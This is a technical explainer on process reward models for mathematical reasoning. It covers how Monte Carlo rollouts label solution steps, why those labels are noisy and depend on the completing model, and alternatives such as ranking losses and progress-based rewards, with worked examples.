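# Label noise in Monte Carlo process rewards, and what it does to process reward models

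## What is a process reward model, and how do rollouts label its steps?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, and users normally read the score as the probability that the step is correct. Most of the solutions are written by language models to solve mathematics problems, and a step is a line or short paragraph containing one calculation or inference. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, and developers train it on whether the final answer is correct. Both are usually language models that developers have retrained to output scores.

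Developers train a PRM on solutions whose steps are labeled, and many get those labels automatically. Another model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct final answers determines the step's label. That share also depends on which model finishes the solution, so the method mislabels some correct steps and some wrong ones.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, argues that step scores are attractive because they help with credit assignment. When a solution fails, an ORM's training label doesn't show where the error is, so the model has to learn this from many failed solutions. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. A step label shows where the error is. It can also mark a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer through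 faulty reasoning, which an ORM's training label counts as correct.

An example in *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference. An exam question asks for the thirteenth term of an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The answer is −18. The paper's ORM gave 0.84 to a solution that ended in −8 and 0.73 to one that ended in −18. Its PRM scored four steps of the wrong solution at 0.99, 0.53, 0.38 and 0.38, and four steps of the other at 0.99, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.93, so it ranked the pair correctly. However, the solution that reached −18 contains an error as printed. Its second step gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the common difference. The correct sum is 108 + 15*d*, but the PRM gave that step 0.85.

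A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over the possible continuations of a solution. The generator is the policy that wrote the solution being assessed. Researchers use process reward models (PRMs) mainly to choose among a generator's solutions and to train policies by reinforcement learning.

A PRM can be used to choose among many solutions that the generator writes to one problem. This requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get the probability that every step is correct, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest step score. Steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.405 by the first rule and 0.5 by the second. The product tends to be lower for long solutions, since every extra step multiplies in another number below one.

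Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. An ORM gives one reward at the end of the solution, while a PRM can give one at the end of every step. Wang and colleagues also used their model this way.

### Step labels from people

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. They fine-tuned a generator from GPT-4 and had it solve problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Labellers then marked steps positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous steps, such as a technically valid move that doesn't help solve the problem. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and for most of the project they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

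The team mostly showed labellers solutions with a wrong final answer that its current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The team collected 1,085,590 labels. After it discarded quality-control items and steps that labellers could not finish, about 800,000 remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The PRM trained on these labels picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems.

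This human labelling was expensive. Labellers for the main phase first had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, and the team kept testing them afterwards. OpenAI could not afford new human labels for its controlled comparisons of training methods, so it used labels from its largest PRM instead. A university group could probably not repeat the human labelling for each new generator or harder set of problems.

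### The Math-Shepherd recipe

In December 2023, Wang and colleagues published a way to label steps without human labellers. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", an idea they took from Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from game-playing programs. A model that continues from a good step should often reach the known answer.

1. Sample solutions. Two generators, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in MATH and in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The team removed duplicates.
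2. Split each solution into steps. A common rule is to cut at blank lines, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, did when they rebuilt the recipe at Alibaba.
3. Give the problem and the solution up to the end of a given step to a completer, the policy that finishes partial solutions for labelling, and sample *K* continuations. Each continuation, from the step to a final answer, is a rollout. Math-Shepherd's completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, with *K* = 8. The completer may also be the same model as the generator.
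4. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the known answer.
5. Turn the *K* comparisons into a label for the step.
6. Train the PRM to predict the labels.

There are two usual ways to do the fifth item. Write $a_k$ for the final answer of rollout $k$ from step $t$, and $a^*$ for the known answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Then

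$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*].$$

The soft label is the fraction of the *K* rollouts that are correct. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them is correct and 0 otherwise. Both depend on the completer's success rate at that step, the probability that it reaches the correct final answer from there. The soft label estimates this probability directly but coarsely, because with eight rollouts it can take only nine values.

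For the sixth item the standard objective is cross-entropy. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write it for a solution of $T$ steps, with $r_t$ as the PRM's score for step $t$, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big].$$

With a hard label of 1, only the first term of the loss remains. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so training pushes the score up. With a soft label, the loss is smallest when $r_t$ equals $y_t$, as setting the derivative to zero shows. A PRM that fits soft labels well has therefore learned to predict how often the completer succeeds, but its users then treat that prediction as the probability that the step is correct.

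Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because an unmodified language model can learn them by outputting one of two reserved words, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with one that produces a number, and used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. *From Static to Dynamic*, a 2025 mathematics paper, uses soft labels directly in the cross-entropy loss and trains on about 200,000 solutions.

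Math-Shepherd labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. With five steps per solution and eight rollouts per step, each solution would need 40 rollouts, and the whole set about 17.6 million. Wang and colleagues listed this amount of computation as a limitation of the method, but said it costs much less than human annotation.

### One solution, labelled

Suppose Mia buys four pens at 3 dollars each and two notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 50-dollar note. The problem is to find her change, which is 28 dollars. A generator writes the four steps below, with an error in the third, and a completer draws eight rollouts from each step. The rollout counts are invented.

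| Step | Text | Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars. | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Together that is 12 + 10 = 24 dollars. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The change is 50 − 24 = 26 dollars. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 is correct, but one rollout from it made a mistake later, so its soft label is below 1. Its hard label is still 1. Every rollout from step 3 onward uses the incorrect 24 and fails to reach 28, so the hard labels correctly place the first-error position, the index of the first incorrect step, at 3. If a single rollout from step 3 had redone the addition and reached 28, that step's soft label would have been 0.125 and its hard label 1, and the training set would have included the incorrect step as a correct one.

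The solution already states its answer at step 4, so the completer has nothing to add. A final step therefore gets the same label that an ORM would get for the whole solution.

There is also no good answer to whether step 4 is correct. Its subtraction is valid, since 50 − 24 is 26, but the 24 is wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a solution that computes *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3 and then applies the rules of algebra correctly. Rollouts cannot resolve the question, because they all start from text that already contains the mistake.

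Most teams therefore drop every step after the first error. Zhang and colleagues deleted all steps after the first hard label of 0 to avoid confusing the model during training. In the example, they would keep steps 1 to 3. If a PRM scored those steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss would be 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.223, or about 0.43. Lightman and colleagues had also stopped at the first error, partly to limit the human workload and partly to keep their comparison with ORMs simple. Math-Shepherd, by contrast, labelled every step.

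Developers have since used rollout labels beyond school mathematics. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that most standard training sets for PRMs that read both images and text get their labels from rollout estimates. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes PRMs for agents, where the worth of a single action is unclear and developers have to estimate it from how the task turns out. In mathematics and code, reinforcement learning can often use an automatic check of the final answer or a program's tests as its reward, without a learned reward model, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

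### How researchers score a PRM

In a best-of-*N* test, a generator writes *N* solutions to each problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the tester reports the share of picks with a correct final answer. This result is usually reported alongside those for majority voting and pass@*N*. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the *N* solutions and needs no reward model. Pass@*N* is the share of problems for which at least one of the *N* solutions has the right answer, which is the highest score any selection method could reach.

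Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on seven benchmarks. Majority voting reached 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%, so a reward model choosing among the eight solutions could beat majority voting by at most 8.5 points. Math-Shepherd used 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter generator on 500 MATH problems. Majority voting got 39.4%, the ORM 40.4% and the PRM 44.5%. The two papers' figures are not comparable, since the results depend on the generator, the number of solutions per problem, the problems and the rule for combining step scores.

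Best-of-*N* also checks only final answers, so a PRM gets full credit for picking a flawed correct-answer solution, which has a correct final answer but at least one wrong step. The solution with 108 + 30*d* would have counted as a success.

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test directly how well models judge steps. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models: 400 to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. Each solution began with three annotators, and the team added a fourth and then a fifth if needed until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of all solutions during annotation, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably removed some of the hardest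 cases.

The model under test has to identify the position of the first error, or report that there is none. A PRM's answer is the first step whose score falls below a threshold. For PRMs whose scores have no natural cut-off, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part and used it for the other three parts as well. Only the exact position counts as correct, so a PRM that flags step 5 when the first error is in step 3 has failed on that solution.

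This yields two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on error-free solutions, and the ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean. For the released Math-Shepherd PRM on GSM8K, Xie and colleagues list 32.4% and 91.7%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 32.4 \times 91.7}{32.4 + 91.7} = 47.9.$$

The ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 62, which would overstate the performance of a model that misplaced or missed the first error in two out of three flawed solutions. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower accuracy. A PRM that never reported an error would get 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on correct ones, so its F1 would be zero. The overall ProcessBench score is the average of the F1 scores on the four parts, which is 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

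## Why does a step's label depend on the model that finishes the solution?

Rollout labels estimate the completer's success rate. Write $q$ for the question, $s_1, \dots, s_t$ for the solution up to step $t$, and $\pi$ for the completer. Let $\tau$ be a continuation that the completer samples from there, and $a(\tau)$ its final answer. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, define the success rate, in slightly different symbols, as

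$$p_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q,\, s_1, \dots, s_t)}\big[\mathbb{1}[a(\tau) = a^*]\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all continuations the completer might write, each weighted by its probability. The right-hand side contains the question, the steps so far, the completer and the known answer, but no term for whether step $t$ is true or follows from earlier steps. A different completer gives a different $p_t$ for the same step.

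*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness without reference to a completer. A step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding text, and a partial solution counts as wrong from its first wrong step onward. If a solution makes a mistake at step 3 and corrects it at step 5, the completer's chance of reaching the right answer falls and then rises again, but the partial solution still counts as wrong.

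The success rate at a step is also the average of the success rates after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the completer is to write that next step. A step's label therefore depends on which mistakes the completer tends to make later and which it tends to repair.

### Sampling error and completer-dependent bias

A label can be off because *K* rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. This is sampling error. The success rate itself can also be far from the truth about the step, and this is a bias that depends on the completer. For soft labels the two add up neatly. Let $c$ be 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. The average squared distance between the soft label and $c$ is

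$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_t^{\text{soft}} - c)^2\big] = \frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{K} + (p_t - c)^2.$$

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as *K* grows, and the second is the squared bias, which does not depend on *K*.

Sampling error is not negligible. At a success rate of 0.5, the soft label from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.18, and halving that takes 32 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues call eight rollouts a crude, high-variance estimate, but doubt that more would be worth the extra computation. When a step is correct but the completer succeeds from it only one time in ten, bias is a much larger problem than sampling error. With eight rollouts, sampling contributes 0.011 to the expected squared error and bias contributes 0.81, so unlimited rollouts would remove only about 1% of the total.

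### False positives: the completer gets past the mistake

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two perfect squares differ by 133 and the problem asks for their smallest possible sum. A partial solution calls the squares *x*² and *y*², correctly factors the difference as (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*), and then claims that 133 is 13 × 10, when it is 7 × 19. From this point a weak completer solved *x* + *y* = 13 and *x* − *y* = 10, got *x* = 23/2 and *y* = 3/2, and gave a wrong answer. A strong completer wrote that *x* and *y* would then not be integers, listed the true factor pairs of 133, and reached the correct answer, 205, so only its rollout counts in favour of the wrong step.

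The strong completer repaired the mistake by rejecting the earlier equations in its text. A completer can also repair a mistake without mentioning it. In the example of Mia's change, the third step added 12 and 10 and got 24. A rollout from there might continue with "The change is 50 − 22 = 28 dollars", which uses the correct total.

A rollout can also reach the right answer by luck. Another rollout might write 50 − 24 = 28, so that a second slip cancels the first. Some errors cancel without a second slip. In the arithmetic-sequence problem, the Math-Shepherd solution reached the correct *d* = −3 despite its wrong six-term sum, 108 + 30*d*. The Math-Shepherd paper omits the steps in between, but the solution may have found the seven-term sum by adding the seventh term, 18 + 6*d*, to the six-term sum. Then 108 + 30*d* would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel, leaving 18 + 6*d*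 = 0.

Guessing is a particular problem with multiple-choice questions. A completer that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time from any step, so at least one of eight rollouts will be right with probability 0.90. Wang, Liu and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones to discourage guessing.

Models often reach right answers through unsound reasoning, even when they start from the question alone. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of the solutions where Qwen2.5-Math-7B got the right answer. The judge was a model rather than a human, but the result suggests that a successful rollout is weak evidence that any single step is correct. The evidence is weakest when successes are rare. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* reports that when only a few rollouts from a step succeed,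 it is typically for incidental reasons, such as a later self-correction.

### False negatives: the completer fails later

A correct step gets a low label when the completer makes mistakes after it. Xie and colleagues show a solution that subtracts 212 from 2121, both in base 3. Its second calculation correctly converts 212 to base 10: 2 × 9 + 1 × 3 + 2 = 23. To finish from there, a completer still has to subtract 23 from 70, which is 2121 in base 10, and write the result, 47, in base 3 as 1202. An error in either calculation makes the rollout wrong, which lowers the label of the correct step.

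Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on rollout labels, and it gave this conversion a score of 40 out of 100 but gave the equally correct conversion of 2121 a score of 91. They attribute the low score to the completer's failures. This evidence is indirect because the score is a trained model's output, not a rollout label.

The chance of a later failure grows with the number of steps left. Suppose a completer gets each remaining step right with probability 0.8 and never repairs a mistake. Its success rate is 0.8² = 0.64 with two steps left and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 with ten. Early steps of long solutions can therefore get very low success rates, even when those steps are simple.

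False negatives are also harder to spot than open repairs, which are visible in the rollout's text. Xie and colleagues point out that a later failure gives no observable evidence that the earlier step was wrong.

A wrong reference answer has the same effect as a completer that never succeeds. If $a^*$ is wrong, even a perfect completer has a success rate of zero from every correct step. Ding and colleagues found that adding synthetic problems to their training data made their PRM significantly worse, and they suspected that many of these problems were unsolvable or had incorrect answers.

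### The arithmetic of hard labels

A hard label is 0 only when all *K* rollouts fail. The rollouts are independent, so

$$P(y_t^{\text{hard}} = 0) = (1 - p_t)^K.$$

Suppose the completer solves a hard problem from a correct step with probability 0.1. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, in which case the step is mislabeled "incorrect". On another problem, the completer might recover from an incorrect step with probability 0.2. At least one of eight rollouts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83, in which case the step is mislabeled "correct".

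| Rollouts *K* | False negative (correct step, success rate 0.1) | False positive (incorrect step, success rate 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 0.03 | above 0.99 |

Extra rollouts reduce false negatives but add false positives, because with enough rollouts every step with a success rate above zero gets a hard label of 1. Math-Shepherd reports that its hard labels became less accurate beyond four rollouts, and suggests false positives as the cause. A stricter threshold would not separate the correct step in the table from the incorrect one, because the incorrect step has the higher success rate.

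These probabilities also affect which step the labels mark as the first error. Ding and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the completer can still correct the first mistake but fails once more errors accumulate. Suppose the first error is at step 3, and the success rates after steps 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.05 and 0. With eight rollouts per step, the first label of 0 falls on step 3 with probability 0.06, step 4 with probability 0.63 and step 5 with probability 0.32. The labels would probably show that the solution has an error, but would place it one or two steps late.

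False negatives move the first-error position earlier. A correct step with a success rate of 0.3 gets a hard label of 0 if all eight rollouts fail, which has probability 0.7⁸ = 0.06. If a solution has five such steps in a row, there is a 26% chance that at least one gets a 0. Teams that drop everything after the first 0 would then also lose the correct steps that follow it.

Some labelling methods depend heavily on these errors being rare. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google method that applies the hard-label rule "regardless of false positives". To save computation, the method starts with rollouts from the middle of the solution. It looks for the first error in the second half if any rollout succeeds and in the first half if none does, then keeps halving until one step remains. An eight-step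 solution needs three rounds of rollouts instead of up to eight.

The search assumes that there are no false positives or false negatives. Suppose the first error is at step 3 of 8, and the completer, continuing from the text up to step 4, still reaches the correct answer with probability 0.2. With eight rollouts, the search moves on to steps 5 to 8 with probability 0.83, and it cannot return to step 3 after that.

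### The same step with a strong and a weak completer

The success rates in these calculations depend on the completer as much as on the step. Suppose a strong completer reaches the right answer with probability 0.9 from a correct step and 0.5 from an incorrect one, while a weak completer's probabilities from the same two steps are 0.1 and 0.02.

| Completer | Step | Success rate | Chance of hard label 1, *K* = 8 | Chance of hard label 1, *K* = 32 |
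|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Correct | 0.9 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Strong | Incorrect | 0.5 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Weak | Correct | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Weak | Incorrect | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The strong completer's hard labels are almost always 1, so they barely distinguish the two steps. The weak completer usually labels the incorrect step 0, but it also labels the correct step 0 43% of the time. With eight rollouts each, the two completers' labels differ 43% of the time for the correct step and 85% of the time for the incorrect one. Increasing to 32 rollouts nearly eliminates the weak completer's false negatives but raises its false positive rate from 15% to 48%.

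Soft labels preserve more of the difference between the correct and incorrect steps, because each completer still has a higher success rate from the correct one. But if a training set mixes labels from both completers, an incorrect step can have a soft label of about 0.5 while a correct step has one of about 0.1.

This also means that the chance of a wrong label depends on the step and the completer. In the table, it ranges from almost zero to almost one with eight rollouts. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* assumes in its mathematical analysis that every label flips with the same probability, but it acknowledges that the real noise varies from step to step.

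### Why the difficulty of the problem matters

Ding and colleagues argue that labels are good only when the completer's ability matches the problem's difficulty. On a very easy problem, a capable completer may reach the right answer from any partial solution, even an incorrect one, so false positives dominate. On an olympiad problem, a weak completer fails from nearly any partial solution, even a correct one, so false negatives dominate. In both cases, the success rate hardly depends on whether the step is correct, so the label is weak evidence of the step's correctness.

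The best case lies in between. If a completer succeeds with probability 0.7 from a correct step and 0.02 from an incorrect one, eight rollouts give a false negative less than 0.01% of the time and a false positive 15% of the time. But developers cannot choose these two rates separately, because the skill that lets a completer finish a correct solution also helps it repair a wrong one.

Ding and colleagues checked this account on the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench, using four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and eight rollouts per step. They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch to measure how often it could solve it. As the argument predicts, labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer seldom solved. The distribution of labels that placed it too late depended more on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct,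 these labels were concentrated on questions it usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its ability to correct errors, while for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct they were spread more evenly.

In this test, labels with exactly the right first-error position were mostly on questions the completer usually solved, so a weak completer seems to have been a bigger problem than a strong one. One likely reason is that ProcessBench includes many error-free solutions. A completer that nearly always solves the question will label those correctly, because they contain no errors to repair.

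A completer's ability depends on its training data as well as its size. Math-Shepherd trained a 70-billion-parameter completer on different versions of the GSM8K training set and compared its soft labels with human labels on 160 steps. Removing the questions behind those steps from the training data made the labels markedly worse. It concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. That probably helps most with false negatives, since a completer that has memorised an answer can also reach it from a wrong step, which produces a false positive.

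False positives also occur on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that ended in the right answer, on four datasets ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The share with a flawed step rose with difficulty. If rollouts behave the same way, a completer's successes on harder problems are both rarer and less reliable as evidence that the earlier steps were correct.

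## Is a policy-dependent label an error, or the answer to a different question?

Researchers disagree about what a step label should measure. Xie and colleagues hold that correctness is an intrinsic property of the written reasoning, so changing the completer should not change the label, and if two completers give one step different hard labels, at least one label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also want labels to measure correctness, and argue that training on rollout labels in effect produces a value model, even if the result is called a PRM. A PRM judges whether the current step is correct, while a value model, a term from reinforcement learning, predicts how likely a policy is to succeed from the current position.

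Math-Shepherd defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Under that definition, the completer's success rate is the target, so a wrong step from which the completer usually recovers should get a high label.

A label can still be wrong under this definition. Math-Shepherd's completer was much smaller than the largest generators whose solutions its PRMs ranked, and a label can estimate the small model's success rate well but the large one's poorly. Math-Shepherd also acknowledges that its definition introduces "some degree of noise", which makes sense only if potential is a proxy for something else, presumably correctness.

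### Two steps that separate the definitions

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) includes a solution to the equation $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, whose only answer is 5. The usual method isolates the square root and then squares both sides. Suppose a solver instead squares immediately and writes $x^2 = 27 - 2x + 8\sqrt{11-2x}$. This step is valid, but it leaves the root in place and makes the equation messier. A weak completer might succeed 60% of the time from the question but only 20% of the time after this step. Someone choosing which partial solution that completer should continue therefore has good reason to drop the step, even though it should pass a check for mistakes.

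The printed solution, by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, contains the opposite case. Its first three steps correctly reach $x^2 - 8x + 16 = 11 - 2x$. Step 4 subtracts 11 from both sides but loses a minus sign, giving $x^2 - 8x + 5 = 2x$. A capable completer could easily fix this because the correct equation is in the step before. The partial solution may therefore be worth keeping in a search, but for a student reading it, step 4 is an error however often a completer would have fixed it.

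Li and Li describe one extreme case in which the two definitions agree. If a policy never errs after a correct step and never recovers from a wrong one, its success rate is 1 after every correct step and 0 after every wrong one. Real completers sometimes err after a correct step and sometimes recover from a wrong one.

### Is correctness itself clear-cut?

Xie and colleagues assume that each step is either correct or incorrect. Redundant steps do not quite fit this division. A line that restates the question is true but useless, and OpenAI's labellers could label such steps "neutral". Math-Shepherd reports little difference between training with two classes and with three, so the choice may not matter much in practice.

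Steps after an error are harder to classify, as with the subtraction 50 − 24 in Mia's change, and a second error makes them harder still. Step 5 of the printed solution validly subtracts 2*x* and gets $x^2 - 10x + 5 = 0$. Step 6 then incorrectly factors this as $(x-5)(x-1) = 0$, which expands to $x^2 - 6x + 5 = 0$. A correct step 4 would have led to exactly that equation, so the second error cancels the first. A judge will reject step 6 if asked whether it follows from step 5, but accept it if asked whether it is true of the original problem. The last step answers "5 and 1", which is wrong because 1 does not satisfy the original equation.

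A step's correctness therefore doesn't depend on a completer, though after the first error it depends on the labeling convention. Math-Shepherd's labels, which Li and Li trained on, usually count every step from the first error onward as wrong, while Zhang and colleagues deleted the steps after it. The position of the first error is mostly unaffected by this choice. In this example, it is step 4 under either convention.

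### Ranking the steps instead of classifying them

Li and Li try to connect the two definitions. Their target is the success rate of an ideal policy. Nobody can sample from that policy, so they use correctness labels to infer the order of its success rates. They assume that the ideal policy is much more likely to write a correct step than a wrong one after a correct partial solution, and that it reaches the right answer more often from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one.

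Reinforcement learning calls the expected future reward after an action its Q-value. Here that is the success rate after a step, which Li and Li rescale so that it can take any value. Let $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m$ be the correct steps in order, $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ the wrong ones, and $Q_0$ the value of the question alone. Their theorem gives the order

$$Q_{w_n} < \dots < Q_{w_1} \ll Q_0 < Q_{c_1} < \dots < Q_{c_m}.$$

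The value rises with each correct step because fewer chances to go wrong remain. After an error, each further wrong step leaves fewer chances to recover, so the value falls. The double sign marks a large gap.

To train a model to reproduce this order, Li and Li replace cross-entropy with a comparative loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=0}^{m} \log \frac{\exp(Q_{c_t})}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}\exp(Q_{c_q}) + \sum_{w}\exp(Q_w + \zeta)},$$

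where $c_0$ stands for the question, with its value fixed at 0, and the last sum runs over the wrong steps. Each correct step has to outscore the earlier correct steps and all the wrong ones. The margin $\zeta$ is a positive number added to the wrong steps' scores, which forces a wider gap. The loss ignores the order among wrong steps. A version that included it did worse, and Li and Li blame noisy labels after the first error.

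On the square-root problem, an ordinary PRM trained with cross-entropy gave the seven steps scores that fell from 0.92 to 0.40, with 0.85 at step 3 and 0.63 at step 4. The ranking model's scores, converted to probabilities, fell from 0.48 at step 3 to 0.004 at step 4, which makes the error much easier to locate. With 128 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, best-of-*N* accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 39.8% with the ordinary PRM and 51.4% with the ranking model. The gains for the other two generators were smaller, at 2.0 and 2.6 points with the better margin.

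Li and Li also checked the theorem on 256 solutions of more than six steps, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy and 32 rollouts per step. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they mostly followed the predicted order. The order can still fail in a particular solution, because the proof effectively treats all correct partial solutions alike. Squaring too early is a correct step that may lower the success rate. Step 6 of the printed solution may raise it, since a completer that checks both roots will find that only 5 works. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) later tested the ranking loss, cross-entropy and squared error as three standard training objectives.

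### Rewarding the change in success rate

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, dispute that correctness is the right target for search or reinforcement learning at all. They argue that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. They also object to using the success rate itself, because it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. Their alternative is progress, the change that a step makes to the success rate:

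$$A_t(\mu) = p_t(\mu) - p_{t-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the completer, which they call the prover, and $p_0$ is its success rate from the question alone. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called an advantage.

The difference matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions by one step at a time and keeps only the most promising. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one candidate step lowers the success rate by 0.05, and another, from a less promising partial solution, raises it by 0.20. Ranking by success rate alone keeps the first and discards the second. Setlur and colleagues instead score each candidate by $p_t(\pi) + \alpha A_t(\mu)$, where $\pi$ is the base policy they want to improve and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

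The prover has to differ from the base policy, because reinforcement learning from final answers already reinforces steps that raise the base policy's own chance of success. Rewarding them again gives no new direction for the update. A very strong or very weak prover doesn't help much either, because it succeeds from almost anywhere or almost nowhere, so measured progress is near zero. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the base policy's improvement that rises when the prover separates the base policy's possible next steps more sharply, and falls when the two policies rank those steps in opposite orders.

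One family of provers draws *K* continuations from the base policy and succeeds if any of them does. If the base policy's success rate is $p$, the prover's is $1-(1-p)^K$, which is also the probability that a hard label from *K* rollouts equals 1. Suppose the base policy succeeds with probability 0.3 after one candidate step and 0.1 after another, a gap of 0.20. The prover's gap is 0.42 for *K* = 4 but 0.03 for *K* = 32. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Setlur and colleagues likewise found that *K* = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

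### A four-step example

Suppose a generator writes the solution below to the problem about Mia's change from 50 dollars, where the correct answer is 28. The success rates are invented, and the rate is 0.7 for completions that start from the question alone.

| Step | Text | Correct? | Success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost 12 dollars. | Yes | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 2 | Mia bought two kinds of item. | Yes, but useless | 0.8 | 0 |
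| 3 | With the notebooks, that is 12 + 10 = 24 dollars. | No | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | No, 12 + 10 = 22, so the change is 28 dollars. | Yes, as a repair | 1 | +0.8 |

The progress column adds up to 0.3. Every intermediate success rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} A_t = p_4 - p_0 = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3.$$

If step 4 had given the wrong answer, the total would have been 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Adding useless sentences after step 2 would not change the total, but if the reward were the success rate itself, each one would add another 0.8.

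Label noise cancels in the total in the same way. If a false positive raises the value after step 3 from 0.2 to 1, step 3 gets +0.2 and step 4 gets 0. The wrong step now gets credit, but the total is still 0.3. The sum of the raw success rates, by contrast, would rise from 2.8 to 3.6.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this result. Take a reinforcement learning problem with states $s$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

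$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The addition lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it cannot change which action is best. Here a state is a partial solution, an action adds a step, and $\Phi$ can be the success rate.

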